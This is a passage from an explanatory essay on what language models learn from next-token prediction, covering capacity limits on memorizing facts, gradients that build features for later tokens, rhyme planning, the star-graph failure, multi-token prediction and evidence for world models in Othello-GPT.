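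Nolfi makes a similar point when he explains how training can produce skills that are only indirectly related to predicting the next word. He names three factors that make this possible. First, the prediction error is very informative because it changes whenever the model's skills improve or get worse. Second, written language is more predictable than, say, a robot's interaction with its surroundings, where tiny differences can grow into large ones. Third, there is a huge amount of text to train on.

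Nolfi's main example of an indirect skill is theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think and want. To predict what a character in a story will say next, it helps to infer the character's goals and to distinguish what has happened from what the character knows. Nolfi cites a study in which GPT-4 solved 95% of 40 classic false-belief tasks, though he adds that language models do not always match people on such tasks. GPT-4 had also gone through post-training, so its score does not show what prediction alone can do. His other examples are logical reasoning and judging which actions are possible with an object. Nolfi expects skills acquired this way to work well together, because each one improves prediction only as far as it fits in with the others. For example, storing facts does not improve a model's predictions if the model can't connect them with the wording of a sentence.

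But Nolfi's claim that the error always reflects changes in skill is too strong, and rare facts are the clearest counterexample. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed 320,000 invented biographies into ordinary web text. Each gave a person's birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. When biographies made up 25% of the text or less, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them. Its accuracy began to climb steadily only when the share passed 30%. At a 20% share, accuracy stayed near zero even after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

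Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. A model lowers its loss most by using its capacity where each bit reduces loss the most. As long as learning better grammar or more common facts reduces loss more than learning the biographies would, the model learns almost nothing about the people in them. A larger model has more capacity left after learning these more useful things, so it begins to learn the biographies when they make up a smaller share of the training data. The explanation also suggests a way to get a model to memorize more people. When Gu and colleagues randomly removed some of the biographies so that the rest appeared more often, the model memorized more people in total.

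Pan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory and experiments. Models learn syntax first, then facts in order of frequency. A model fails to learn facts below a certain frequency, which depends on its size, however long it trains. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had earlier proposed that networks acquire knowledge and skills in separate chunks, starting with the most frequently used. In this theory, if the frequencies follow a power law, loss also falls as a power law as models grow. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with longer training.

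How quickly a model learns also depends on the method used to adjust its parameters. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary gradient descent reduces the loss on infrequent words more slowly than on frequent ones. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* reports that Adam, a variant that scales the step for each parameter separately, has less of this problem. Some training methods may therefore take far longer than others to find an available gain, even when the model has room for it.

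By this analysis, a model gains more from learning to solve the imagined detective novel than from learning one person's biography. In the experiment with a 20% share, all the text about any one person made up about one token in 1.6 million, so the names of culprits, at one in 10,000, would be 160 times as common. More importantly, the skill of weighing clues applies to every such novel, and probably to news reports and court judgments as well, while someone's birthplace helps only with text about that person. But a model may still fail to learn a skill. Gu and colleagues found the same kind of threshold when they replaced the biographies with exercises in calculating the slope of a line.

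### Why general rules can beat memorized text

A model could also lower its loss by memorizing passages, without learning anything that applies to new text. The main reason to expect it to learn general rules too is that a rule can take up much less of the model's capacity than memorized passages.

In the shell game, each of the twenty swaps can be any one of three, so there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences. A model that memorized the answer to each sequence would need a table with 3.5 billion entries. A model that tracks the coin needs only nine entries, which give the coin's new position for each of its three current positions and each of the three swaps. The same nine entries also work for 21 swaps, while the memorized table would have to triple in size. The coin's position is a latent variable, a state that shapes the text without being written in it. Tracking latent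 variables takes fewer parameters than memorizing when many different contexts lead to the same state.

The minimum description length principle makes this idea precise. As Finzi and colleagues explain, it selects the model H that minimizes L(H) − log P(x | H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and −log P(x | H) is the number needed to describe the data x given the model. A rule that replaces a long table reduces L(H) without increasing −log P(x | H).

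The first part can be very large. In tests by Delétang and colleagues, Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, while the ordinary program gzip compressed it to 32.3%. But storing the model's parameters takes 14 gigabytes, so if we include them, the compressed text is 14 times as large as the original.

With trillions of tokens of training text, though, a general skill can save more bits than it takes to store. Suppose the largest K2 model uses 16 bits per parameter. Its 379 billion parameters then hold about 6 trillion bits, or 0.4 bits for each of its 15.1 trillion training tokens. Without prediction, writing out a token from a vocabulary of 250,624 takes about 18 bits, so the model can't have memorized more than a small part of its training text word for word. Over the same amount of text, a detective skill that saved 0.00014 to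 0.0002 bits per token would save 2 to 3 billion bits. It would shorten the total description even if it took up 100 million parameters, or 1.6 billion bits. A fact that appears 100 times and saves 3 bits each time saves only 300 bits.

This argument has a gap. The training loss includes only the second part of the description, so it doesn't penalize a model for using more parameters. Developers fix the number of parameters in advance, so the pressure toward short rules comes mainly from limited capacity, and a model with spare capacity can also memorize. Pan and colleagues expect a model to fit pure noise, such as which of several equivalent phrasings a writer happened to choose, only after it has captured the regularities. This doesn't apply to a passage that appears thousands of times on the web, because memorizing it takes little capacity relative to how much it reduces the loss.

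Memorizing also helps less when a model trains on most of its text only once, as it usually does with web pages. The loss on a new page falls only if something the model learned from other pages helps predict it. But developers often repeat high-quality sources many times, so memorizing helps most with the text they most want the model to learn from.

Even a short rule that works on new text may not represent the world. The rule "the culprit is the least likely suspect" is shorter than any theory of motives and alibis, and it might predict the culprit nearly as well in many novels. Limited capacity favors both such shortcuts and understanding, and only experiments can show which a particular model has learned.

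### Theorems and their assumptions

Several researchers have tried to replace parts of this argument with proofs. An early attempt, *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023), models language as a network that links each piece of text to the skills needed to understand it, and measures understanding with fill-in-the-blank questions. Its key assumption is that the links are random. If a model fails on only a few pieces of text, its failures can't be concentrated on many skills, because each skill is linked to a random sample of the texts. A low loss therefore implies competence at most skills.

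The argument depends heavily on the assumption that skills and texts are linked at random. In real text, skills come in clusters. Reading chess notation matters in chess books and almost nowhere else, so a model could fail at it completely and still have a very low average loss. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) makes the theory more realistic by adding concepts between texts and skills and letting advanced skills depend on simpler ones.

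Cao and Vempala prove that a model whose loss can't fall any further must produce text that no test of limited size can tell from real text. Such a test, called a distinguisher, takes a context and the next k tokens and classifies the tokens as real text or model output. For mathematical text, it could be a program that checks whether each step of a calculation is correct. If a distinguisher can tell the two apart, there is a way to change the model's probabilities that makes passages failing the test less likely and lowers the loss. The proof doesn't require a list of skills, and developers don't need to know what the tests are.

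In the formal version, the model and the tests are recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformers behind current language models. Minimizing the loss at two slightly different sizes produces, with a probability of at least 0.9, a model whose output no test up to a chosen size can distinguish from the training text with an average advantage of more than ε. The required model size grows only polynomially with k, 1/ε and the size of the tests, and does not depend on the length of the document. But the bound on the model's running time grows faster than exponentially with k.

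The theorem also assumes that training minimizes the loss. If a test has an advantage of ε, the proof guarantees only that the loss per token can fall by ε²/4k. For an advantage of 0.1 and a window of 100 tokens, that is 0.000025 nats, or about 0.00004 bits. This is even less than the gain from identifying the murderer, so the proof assumes that training finds very small gains, which is the point in doubt. A model that passes the tests also resembles its training text, errors included, so if 5% of the calculations in that text are wrong, about 5% of the model's will be wrong too.

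Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, ask what a model that predicts perfectly must have inside it. They assume that a set of hidden concepts, such as the topic and the sentiment, generates both the context and the next token. Each concept has a limited number of possible values. Under further conditions, they show that the activations f(x) that the model computes from a context x satisfy

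f(x) ≈ A [log p(c | x)] + b

where the bracket contains the log-probability of every possible combination c of concept values, given the context, and A and b are the same for all contexts. In other words, the activations are approximately a linear function of what the context reveals about the concepts. This would explain why simple linear probes so often succeed in reading concepts from activations. Liu and colleagues report results consistent with the formula in simulations and in three families of real models.

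The conditions are demanding. Training must have converged to the true probabilities, and the context and the next token together must almost determine the concepts. The output weights for different tokens must vary enough, and changing from one token to another must have only a limited effect on which concepts are likely. The context must also affect the next token only through the concepts, although in real text the exact wording matters too, as when a writer repeats a phrase.

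The theorem does not require concepts that people would recognize. Whether people would recognize them depends on which concepts we choose at the start. The theorem also does not guarantee that we can recover each concept separately. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, while a model's activations at one position typically contain only thousands of numbers, so different beliefs about the concepts could in principle lead to the same activations.

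## How training on one token at a time builds features for later tokens

In pre-training, what a model computes at each position seems to matter only for predicting the next token. This makes it unclear why a model would learn to track the coin in the shell game with three cups. Tracking the coin lowers the loss at the end of the text, but the tokens right after the seventh swap describe the eighth. If the swaps are random, the coin's position does not help predict those tokens, so the model seems to gain nothing from tracking it at that point.

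Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) study features of this kind in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They define a feature as a quantity that a linear probe can read from a model's activations, and they call it useless at a given position if a perfect predictor of the next token would not need it. Models learn many such features because training adds up the losses on all the tokens in a text, and the loss on one token can change what the network computes at another.

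### How a later loss changes an earlier computation

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use the same parameters to compute activations at every position in the text. Most of the calculation at a position uses only that position's activations. The exception is attention, which brings in information from earlier positions but never from later ones.

Suppose the shell game ends with "The coin is now under the left cup", and the model gives "left" a probability of 1/3. Training then proceeds as follows:

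1. The slope of the loss with respect to the score of "left" is 1/3 − 1, or −2/3.
2. The training program works backward from this slope through the layers, until it reaches an attention step that brought in activations from the end of the last swap.
3. It calculates how the loss on "left" would change if each of those earlier activations were slightly higher.
4. It continues backward to the parameters that produced those activations, and through other attention steps to earlier swaps.
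5. It adjusts all these parameters so that, on the same text, the activations at the swaps would be more useful for predicting "left".

The model doesn't need to foresee the question about the coin, because the whole text is available during training. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the gradient of the total loss ℓ as a double sum:

∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ

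Here θᵢ stands for the parameters as the network uses them at position i, and ℓⱼ is the loss on the prediction at position j. The terms with j = i improve each position's own prediction, while those with j > i adjust the computation at position i to help with later predictions. A text of 1,000 positions has 1,000 terms with j = i and 499,500 with j > i, though many of the terms with j > i may be close to zero.

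### Direct learning, pre-caching and circuit sharing

Rofin and colleagues choose an activation at one layer and position, and divide the gradient according to how it reaches the parameters:

- In direct learning, the gradient comes from the loss on the immediate next token and passes through the chosen activation.
- In pre-caching, it also passes through the activation, but it comes from the loss on later tokens.
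- In circuit sharing, it does not pass through the activation at all. It changes parameters that the network also uses at the chosen position.

The example above illustrates pre-caching. Circuit sharing would occur if other texts reported the coin's position after every swap. Training on those texts would build a circuit for tracking the coin, and the circuit would also run in texts that report its position only at the end.

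To separate the routes, the training program calculates the gradients twice. The second time, it treats the chosen activation as a fixed number, so no gradient passes through it. The gradient that remains is circuit sharing. The part that disappears is direct learning if it came from the loss on the next token, and pre-caching if it came from the loss on later tokens. The three parts add up exactly to the ordinary gradient.

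Rofin and colleagues also trained models with some routes removed. Myopic training, a method from Wu and colleagues, removes pre-caching by stopping gradients from passing through attention to earlier positions. Rofin and colleagues used separate parameters for the first and second halves of each text to limit circuit sharing.

In one toy task, the first half of each sequence was ten random tokens, and the second half repeated whichever token had most often followed "A". To solve it, a model has to record at each random token whether the previous one was "A", although this doesn't help predict the next random token. Models trained with pre-caching got the first answer token right at least 99% of the time on average. Myopic models did so only 76% of the time, with or without shared parameters.

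A further method traces where a particular feature came from. The researchers train a model, fit a probe to the finished version, and then repeat the whole training run from the same initial parameters with the data in the same order. For an activation r, the probe reads the value w·r, where w is the direction it found. At each step of the second run, they calculate the mismatch

R = ½(w·r − w·r*)²

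where r* is the corresponding activation in the finished model. They then measure how much each part of the gradient reduces R, and add up the results over the run. The second run is necessary because w and r* are unknown until the first has finished. This makes the method too expensive for large models.

The method helps explain why the board representation in Othello-GPT is fragile. Othello-GPT is a small transformer that learns to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and its activations carry information about the board. Earlier work found that this information was especially fragile for boards that allow the same next moves. Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer version and counted an occupied square as useful if flipping its piece would change the set of legal moves. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how much each route contributed to representing the squares.

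| Route | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

Direct learning clearly contributed only to the useful squares, which probes read more accurately, especially in the deeper layers. The model still learned something about the other squares, since a piece that doesn't matter now may matter later, and the same parameters process both cases. If two boards allow the same moves, any pressure to tell them apart must come from something other than the loss on the next move. The result is from a single training run and covers only the 16 central squares, and the contributions varied greatly during a game.

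### Preparation or breadcrumbs

A feature can help predict later tokens even if training did not build it for that purpose. For example, recognizing that a passage is about French geography helps predict the next word and probably the next hundred. Wu and colleagues call such features breadcrumbs because the model computes them for the present token and reuses them at later positions. Myopic training still allows breadcrumbs, so the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one measures how much pre-caching helps.

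The first experiment used a task in which it helps to compute values before they are needed. At each position, the model receives a random number x and a switch. It must return x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if the switch is on. A two-layer model can do this easily if it calculates each sine as the number arrives, but struggles to calculate all ten at once. When the switch was on only 1% of the time, about 90% of the sines were never needed. The ordinary model computed them anyway, and its error was 0.096. The myopic model's error was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero.

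With ordinary text, the difference was much smaller. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model thus kept about 94% of the benefit of attention, although training had never adjusted its earlier activations to help with later tokens.

Pre-caching seems to matter more in larger models. Wu and colleagues continued training models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upward, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size. But these models had already been pre-trained in the ordinary way, so some of the gap may come from myopic training disrupting existing circuits.

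Factors other than size also affect the gap. Rofin and colleagues trained a much smaller, four-layer model on simple children's stories and found a far larger gap, with a loss of 2.53 for ordinary training and 3.29 for myopic training. Their experiment differed from the GPT-2 one in text, architecture and length of training, so it is unclear which of these mattered. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well on both versions of the small model, but pre-caching contributed more to a feature that tracked how far into the story a passage came.

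Retraining Gemma 2, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, was too expensive, so Rofin and colleagues removed one feature at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. Features that affected one much more than the other were more often about code, mathematics or text structure. The researchers also trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the model's activations. Features that mainly affected later tokens contributed less to these predictions than features that mainly affected the next one. This favors breadcrumbs as the explanation for why probes can predict upcoming words, though a linear map with such a short range could miss features that prepare for something much later, such as closing a bracket fifty tokens on.

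### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyming verse is a natural test of whether a model prepares for later tokens, because the last word of a line restricts what can come before it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model completed the couplet with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit".

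The researchers approximated parts of the network with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, then traced which of them influenced the output. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to write the line without planning ahead and choose a rhyme only at the last word.

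They then intervened on the original model. Suppressing the features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break and adding one for "green" changed the probable last word, while the same intervention at other positions had no effect. The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which sets up a comparison, and suppressing them led the model toward a phrase that suited "habit". When the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases.

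This is strong evidence that the model sometimes uses a representation of a word well before writing it. It is less clear how often this happens, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some, or the model doesn't always plan. The study also doesn't show which part of training built these features, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is a finished assistant rather than a base model.

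Next-token prediction could certainly encourage features for later tokens. Poets often choose a rhyme first and write toward it, so the words in the middle of a line depend partly on the word at the end. A model that guesses the rhyme can therefore predict the middle words better. During pre-training, the model is guessing what someone else wrote, but when it generates a poem, the same guess helps determine what it writes.

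Later work tested more models with simpler methods. *What's the plan?* (2026) covers 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. It reports that adding the average difference between two sets of activations could change the rhyme a model produced, its answer to a question, and the words before that answer, such as "an" in preparation for "elephant". *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that information about a coming rhyme can be easy to read from activations that have no causal role in producing it. Whether a model had a position where intervening changed the rhyme depended on its size and architecture.

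How far ahead a model prepares also depends on its training data. According to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on an artificial grammar mainly carried information about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths carried information about much more of the path.

### Counting characters to predict a line break

Many old emails, court rulings and code files have lines of limited width. To predict where a line ends, a model has to track how much room is left, although its input is a sequence of token numbers, not an image of the page. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

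In one example, the lines have a maximum width of 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With the space before it and the period after it, the word needs ten characters, but only eight are left, so the model breaks the line. The network produces this result in stages:

1. Attention in the first two layers estimates the number of characters since the last line break from the number and length of the tokens.
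2. At each line break, the activations also record the width of the line that has just ended.
3. Other attention components compare the current count with that width. Several work together, because one alone would confuse, for example, 5 remaining characters with 17.
4. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the word the model is about to write.

The researchers found the character count in a six-dimensional part of the activations. Removing this part greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. In the "aluminum" example, they changed only those six dimensions, replacing the activations for 42 characters with the average activations for other counts, and this was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

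For most of a line, neither the character count nor the line width helps predict the next word. Gurnee and colleagues did not trace the gradients, but the routes that Rofin and colleagues describe suggest an explanation. The character count can arise early in a line through circuit sharing, since the parameters that compute it near the end of a line also run at every other position. The width recorded at a line break looks more like pre-caching, because it is useful mainly to later positions that read it through attention.

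*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the test on open models and reports that size alone does not determine how well they predict line breaks.

### Where the correct answer hides the problem

Gradients from later tokens can build earlier features only while the later tokens are still hard to predict. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a simple task in which this condition fails. The model receives a star-shaped graph, in which several separate paths start from the same point. The connections are listed in random order, and the model has to write out the path that leads to a given goal.

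For example, a graph might have two paths, 1→5→8→4 and 1→7→2→9, with 9 as the goal. The prompt lists the connections as 7→2, 1→5, 8→4, 2→9, 5→8 and 1→7, and the answer is 1, 7, 2, 9. The only hard step is choosing between 5 and 7. A model can do this by working backward from the goal, since 2 leads to 9, 7 leads to 2, and 1 leads to 7.

In ordinary training, however, the model sees the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each new one, which is called teacher forcing. To predict the 2, it can look at the 7 before it and find the connection that begins with 7. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned to look up connections, it predicts every node after the first choice almost perfectly, so those tokens send almost no gradient back to the earlier positions.

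The choice between 5 and 7 is the only remaining training signal for working backward, and partial progress doesn't lower the loss. If each of four backward steps could use any of ten operations, there would be 10,000 combinations, and only the right one would consistently find the first node. With two paths, the model's loss can stay at 1 bit on that node and near zero on the others.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained both transformers and Mamba models on 200,000 examples. The models fitted the training data, but on new graphs with d paths they found the right one only about 1/d of the time, no better than guessing. Given a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, even if it led away from the goal. Writing the path backward from the goal made the task easy enough that even models trained from scratch could solve it.

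In the star-graph task, the model never learns to choose the first step. This problem is different from the accumulation of small errors, a common objection to next-token prediction. A model with a 1% chance of error on each token has about an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens, but it might still have learned how to solve the problem.

In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) argues that the failure is weaker evidence against next-token prediction than it seems. Hiding or replacing some of the earlier answer tokens during training made the task learnable with the usual objective. If the 7 is hidden, for example, the model has to find the 2 by working back one step from the goal, which teaches it part of the full solution.

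Frydenlund also found that the cheat was not the only obstacle. When each path's connections were listed in order, with the paths still mixed together, models learned the task on some graphs even though the cheat remained available. But success declined as the graphs grew, and the tests covered at most five paths and 15 nodes per path.

The star graph is still a counterexample to the idea that training will find any computation that substantially lowers the loss. Transformers can carry out the solution, so *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the failure to optimization. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but did not test, that something similar happens with stories, where a writer may need to decide on a backstory before introducing the conflict it will resolve. However, many words in stories and poems depend on what comes later, so a model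 can lower its loss by learning only part of the solution. The star graph's labels are random and don't provide this partial benefit.

### Training on several tokens at once

A more direct remedy is to change the training objective. In multi-token prediction, the model has k outputs at each position, one to predict each of the next k tokens, and training lowers their average loss. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the finished model generates text using only the output for the next token.

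On star graphs with two paths of five nodes, ordinary training stayed at 50% accuracy however much data the researchers used. Training the model to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples. To see whether the cheat explained the whole difference, Huang and colleagues designed a tree that branches at every step, so that the previous node never determines the next. On this tree, ordinary training improved with more data, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings.

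They studied how the advantage arises in a simplified two-layer transformer on paths of three nodes. The output for the token after next has to predict the goal, which trains the first layer to copy the goal from the prompt. The second layer can then find the node that leads to it. With ordinary training, both layers have to learn their parts from the same loss on the middle node, and neither part helps much without the other.

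The gains varied widely across tasks. In Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 60.3% with ordinary training to 64.9% with seven predicted tokens. In 3-SAT, a logic task where the model must set each variable to true or false so that every condition holds, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5%.

Predicting more tokens does not always solve the star graph either. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models that predicted four tokens failed on graphs with five paths of length five. A model that also learned to rank tokens by how soon they would appear solved them perfectly. Results also depend on whether researchers generate new graphs throughout training or reuse a fixed set. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes the fixed set as harder.

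Developers have used multi-token prediction to train some large models, including DeepSeek-V3. When such a model generates text one token at a time, its proximate function is still next-token prediction, although its training objective also covered later tokens.

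## Whether predictors model the world or rely on shortcuts

Training can build features that track the coin in the shell game, but a network can also lower its loss with shortcuts, which are rules that predict well on familiar data without tracking what produced it. A world model, by contrast, is an internal representation of the state or rules of what the text describes, which the network uses to produce its output. Researchers have set very different standards for showing that a network has a world model.

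*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines a world model as any internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. This definition is common in interpretability research. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) uses a stricter standard, calling a world model faithful only if its representation preserves the state of the environment and changes as the real environment does under the same actions. The paper studied systems built to simulate an environment, not language models, and found that none solved its task using a faithful world model.

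### Four tests

The shell game shows how the standards get stricter.

- **Decoding:** A probe can read the coin's position from the activations.
- **Use:** If researchers change the activations so that the probe reads "left" instead of "right", the model also answers "left".
- **Consistency:** Any two series of swaps that leave the coin under the same cup lead to the same predictions from then on. Series that leave it under different cups lead to different predictions wherever the difference matters.
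- **Transfer:** The model can learn a new task that depends on the coin's position, such as saying whether the coin is under an outer cup, from a few examples. It generalizes from them by position, and not by the wording of the swaps.

A program can predict the next token with high accuracy without modeling the world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a variant of Connect Four, in which players drop disks into seven columns until the grid is full. A program that ignores the board and gives each column a probability of 1/7 predicts only legal moves as long as no column is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

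Vafa and colleagues say that a model fully recovers a world W if, for every state q and every sequence s that leads to q, the model accepts after s exactly the continuations that W allows from q, or L_m(s) = L_W(q). They prove that a model fully recovers W if it never makes a mistake about which next tokens are possible. The Connect Four program shows that a model can predict next tokens almost perfectly without coming close to recovery.

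### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence comes from Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change color. A disc can change color many times, so a list of moves does not directly show the position.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT from scratch on such lists. The vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the center, which start out occupied. The network had eight layers and about 25 million parameters. It received no board and no rules, and nothing in its input indicated which squares are neighbors. They trained one version on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million computer-generated games with random legal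 moves.

On new games, the top prediction of the version trained on random games was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To test for memorization, Li and colleagues retrained the model without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%.

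They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the network's best layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a probe this powerful may have computed the board itself. But the same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time on an untrained network, whose activations also carry some information about the moves, so the probe can't have computed the board entirely on its own.

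*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, so a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. A probe for color has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum of the two can't do. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right 99.6% of the time at the best layer.

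Both teams also tested whether the network uses this information. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a board on which one disc had changed color. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers partly restored the original board. They then compared the edited board's legal moves with the same number of the network's most probable moves, counting wrong inclusions and omissions as errors. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach. Such boards could not have appeared in training, so the network must have been combining information about individual squares.

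Nanda and colleagues needed only one addition at each layer, x′ = x + αp, where x is the activation, p is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the strength. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the board representation to two kinds of seeds arranged to match the exact position in an ongoing Othello game. Decoding the representation is like finding the seeds. Intervening on it is like swapping a seed for one of the other kind and then hearing different moves called out, which is much stronger evidence than finding the seeds.

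The network also uses cues other than the board. From about move 30 on, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough. Editing the board representation still worked in these positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, which suggests the network combines the board with other cues. The representation also depends on gradients from later moves. When Rofin and colleagues blocked those gradients, they could recover much less of the board with probes, although training also became less stable.

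### Other models and other rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board and learned very similar features, so the result doesn't depend on one network design.

Chawla and colleagues changed the rules of Othello. In one variant, only the outermost two trapped discs change color. In another, the trapped discs disappear, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs. They trained small transformers on mixtures of two games, with 20 million sequences from each, and fitted separate probes for each game. Probe directions from one game could edit the model's representation of the board in the other nearly as well as that game's own directions.

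A third variant, called Iago, kept the normal rules but shuffled the tokens, so that the token for one square stood for another. The probe directions for normal Othello and Iago had a similarity of only 0.03. After the team rotated one set to match the other, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions matched in the same way. The team also found a single rotation that turned the activations for a normal game into those for the same game in Iago's vocabulary. The network predicted Iago moves almost perfectly when this rotation was applied at any layer except the last.

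This is good evidence of consistency across vocabularies and rules, but not of transfer to a new task, because the network had trained on both games.

In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (November 2026) examined whether the original Othello-GPT represents the rules of the game as well as the board. The total probability the model gives to illegal moves grows during a game and reaches 7.1% by move 58, even though its top choice is almost always legal. Linear probes on its activations could separate legal moves from illegal ones, and could also distinguish moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. Cao and colleagues did not test whether changing these activations changes the moves, so the evidence for the rules, unlike that for the board, shows only that the information can be decoded.

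### Belief states

In Othello, the moves completely determine the board. When a text leaves the hidden state uncertain, the best a predictor can do is keep a probability for each possible state. This set of probabilities is called a belief state.

For example, suppose a machine has two hidden settings, A and B, and prints "red" or "blue". It prints "red" 80% of the time on A and 30% of the time on B, and the setting has a 10% chance of changing after each word. An observer who starts at 50% for each setting and then reads "red" should raise the probability of A to 0.40/0.55, or 73%. Because the setting may then change, the probability that the machine is on A for the next word is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or 68%. The probability that the next word is also "red" is therefore 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.3, or 64%.

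Small transformers trained on random processes of this kind seem to carry out an equivalent calculation. According to earlier work that Cao and colleagues summarize, a linear probe can read the belief state from their activations. The attention layers build it by adding up small corrections from each earlier token. For a process called Mess3, the possible belief states form a fractal pattern, and the same pattern appears in the activations, so the probe is probably not just picking up a rough correlate of the state. However, this evidence comes from decoding, and from networks trained only on such processes.

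### Many narrow rules

A network can represent the board correctly but compute it in a messy way. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't replay a game of up to 60 moves one move at a time. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Jennifer Lin and colleagues report that the model seems to combine many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board.

One such rule applies when a player has just placed a disc on A4 while B4 and C4 are already occupied. It shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward one owner. The rule is often right, but it also applies in some positions where no discs are trapped. Later layers have to correct the mistake, so the network takes longer to represent the board correctly.

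The team found a different kind of rule in the layers that choose legal moves. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 detect 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly, and 90.6% by a slightly looser standard.

"Bag of heuristics" describes rules that are only usually right better than it describes reliable pattern detectors. A network that reliably detected all 1,036 patterns would have the complete rule for legal moves, written out case by case. It would be much longer than the rule in a manual, but it would be correct on every board. The rules that are only usually right are better candidates for shortcuts, and the team suggests that they may explain the network's rare illegal moves.

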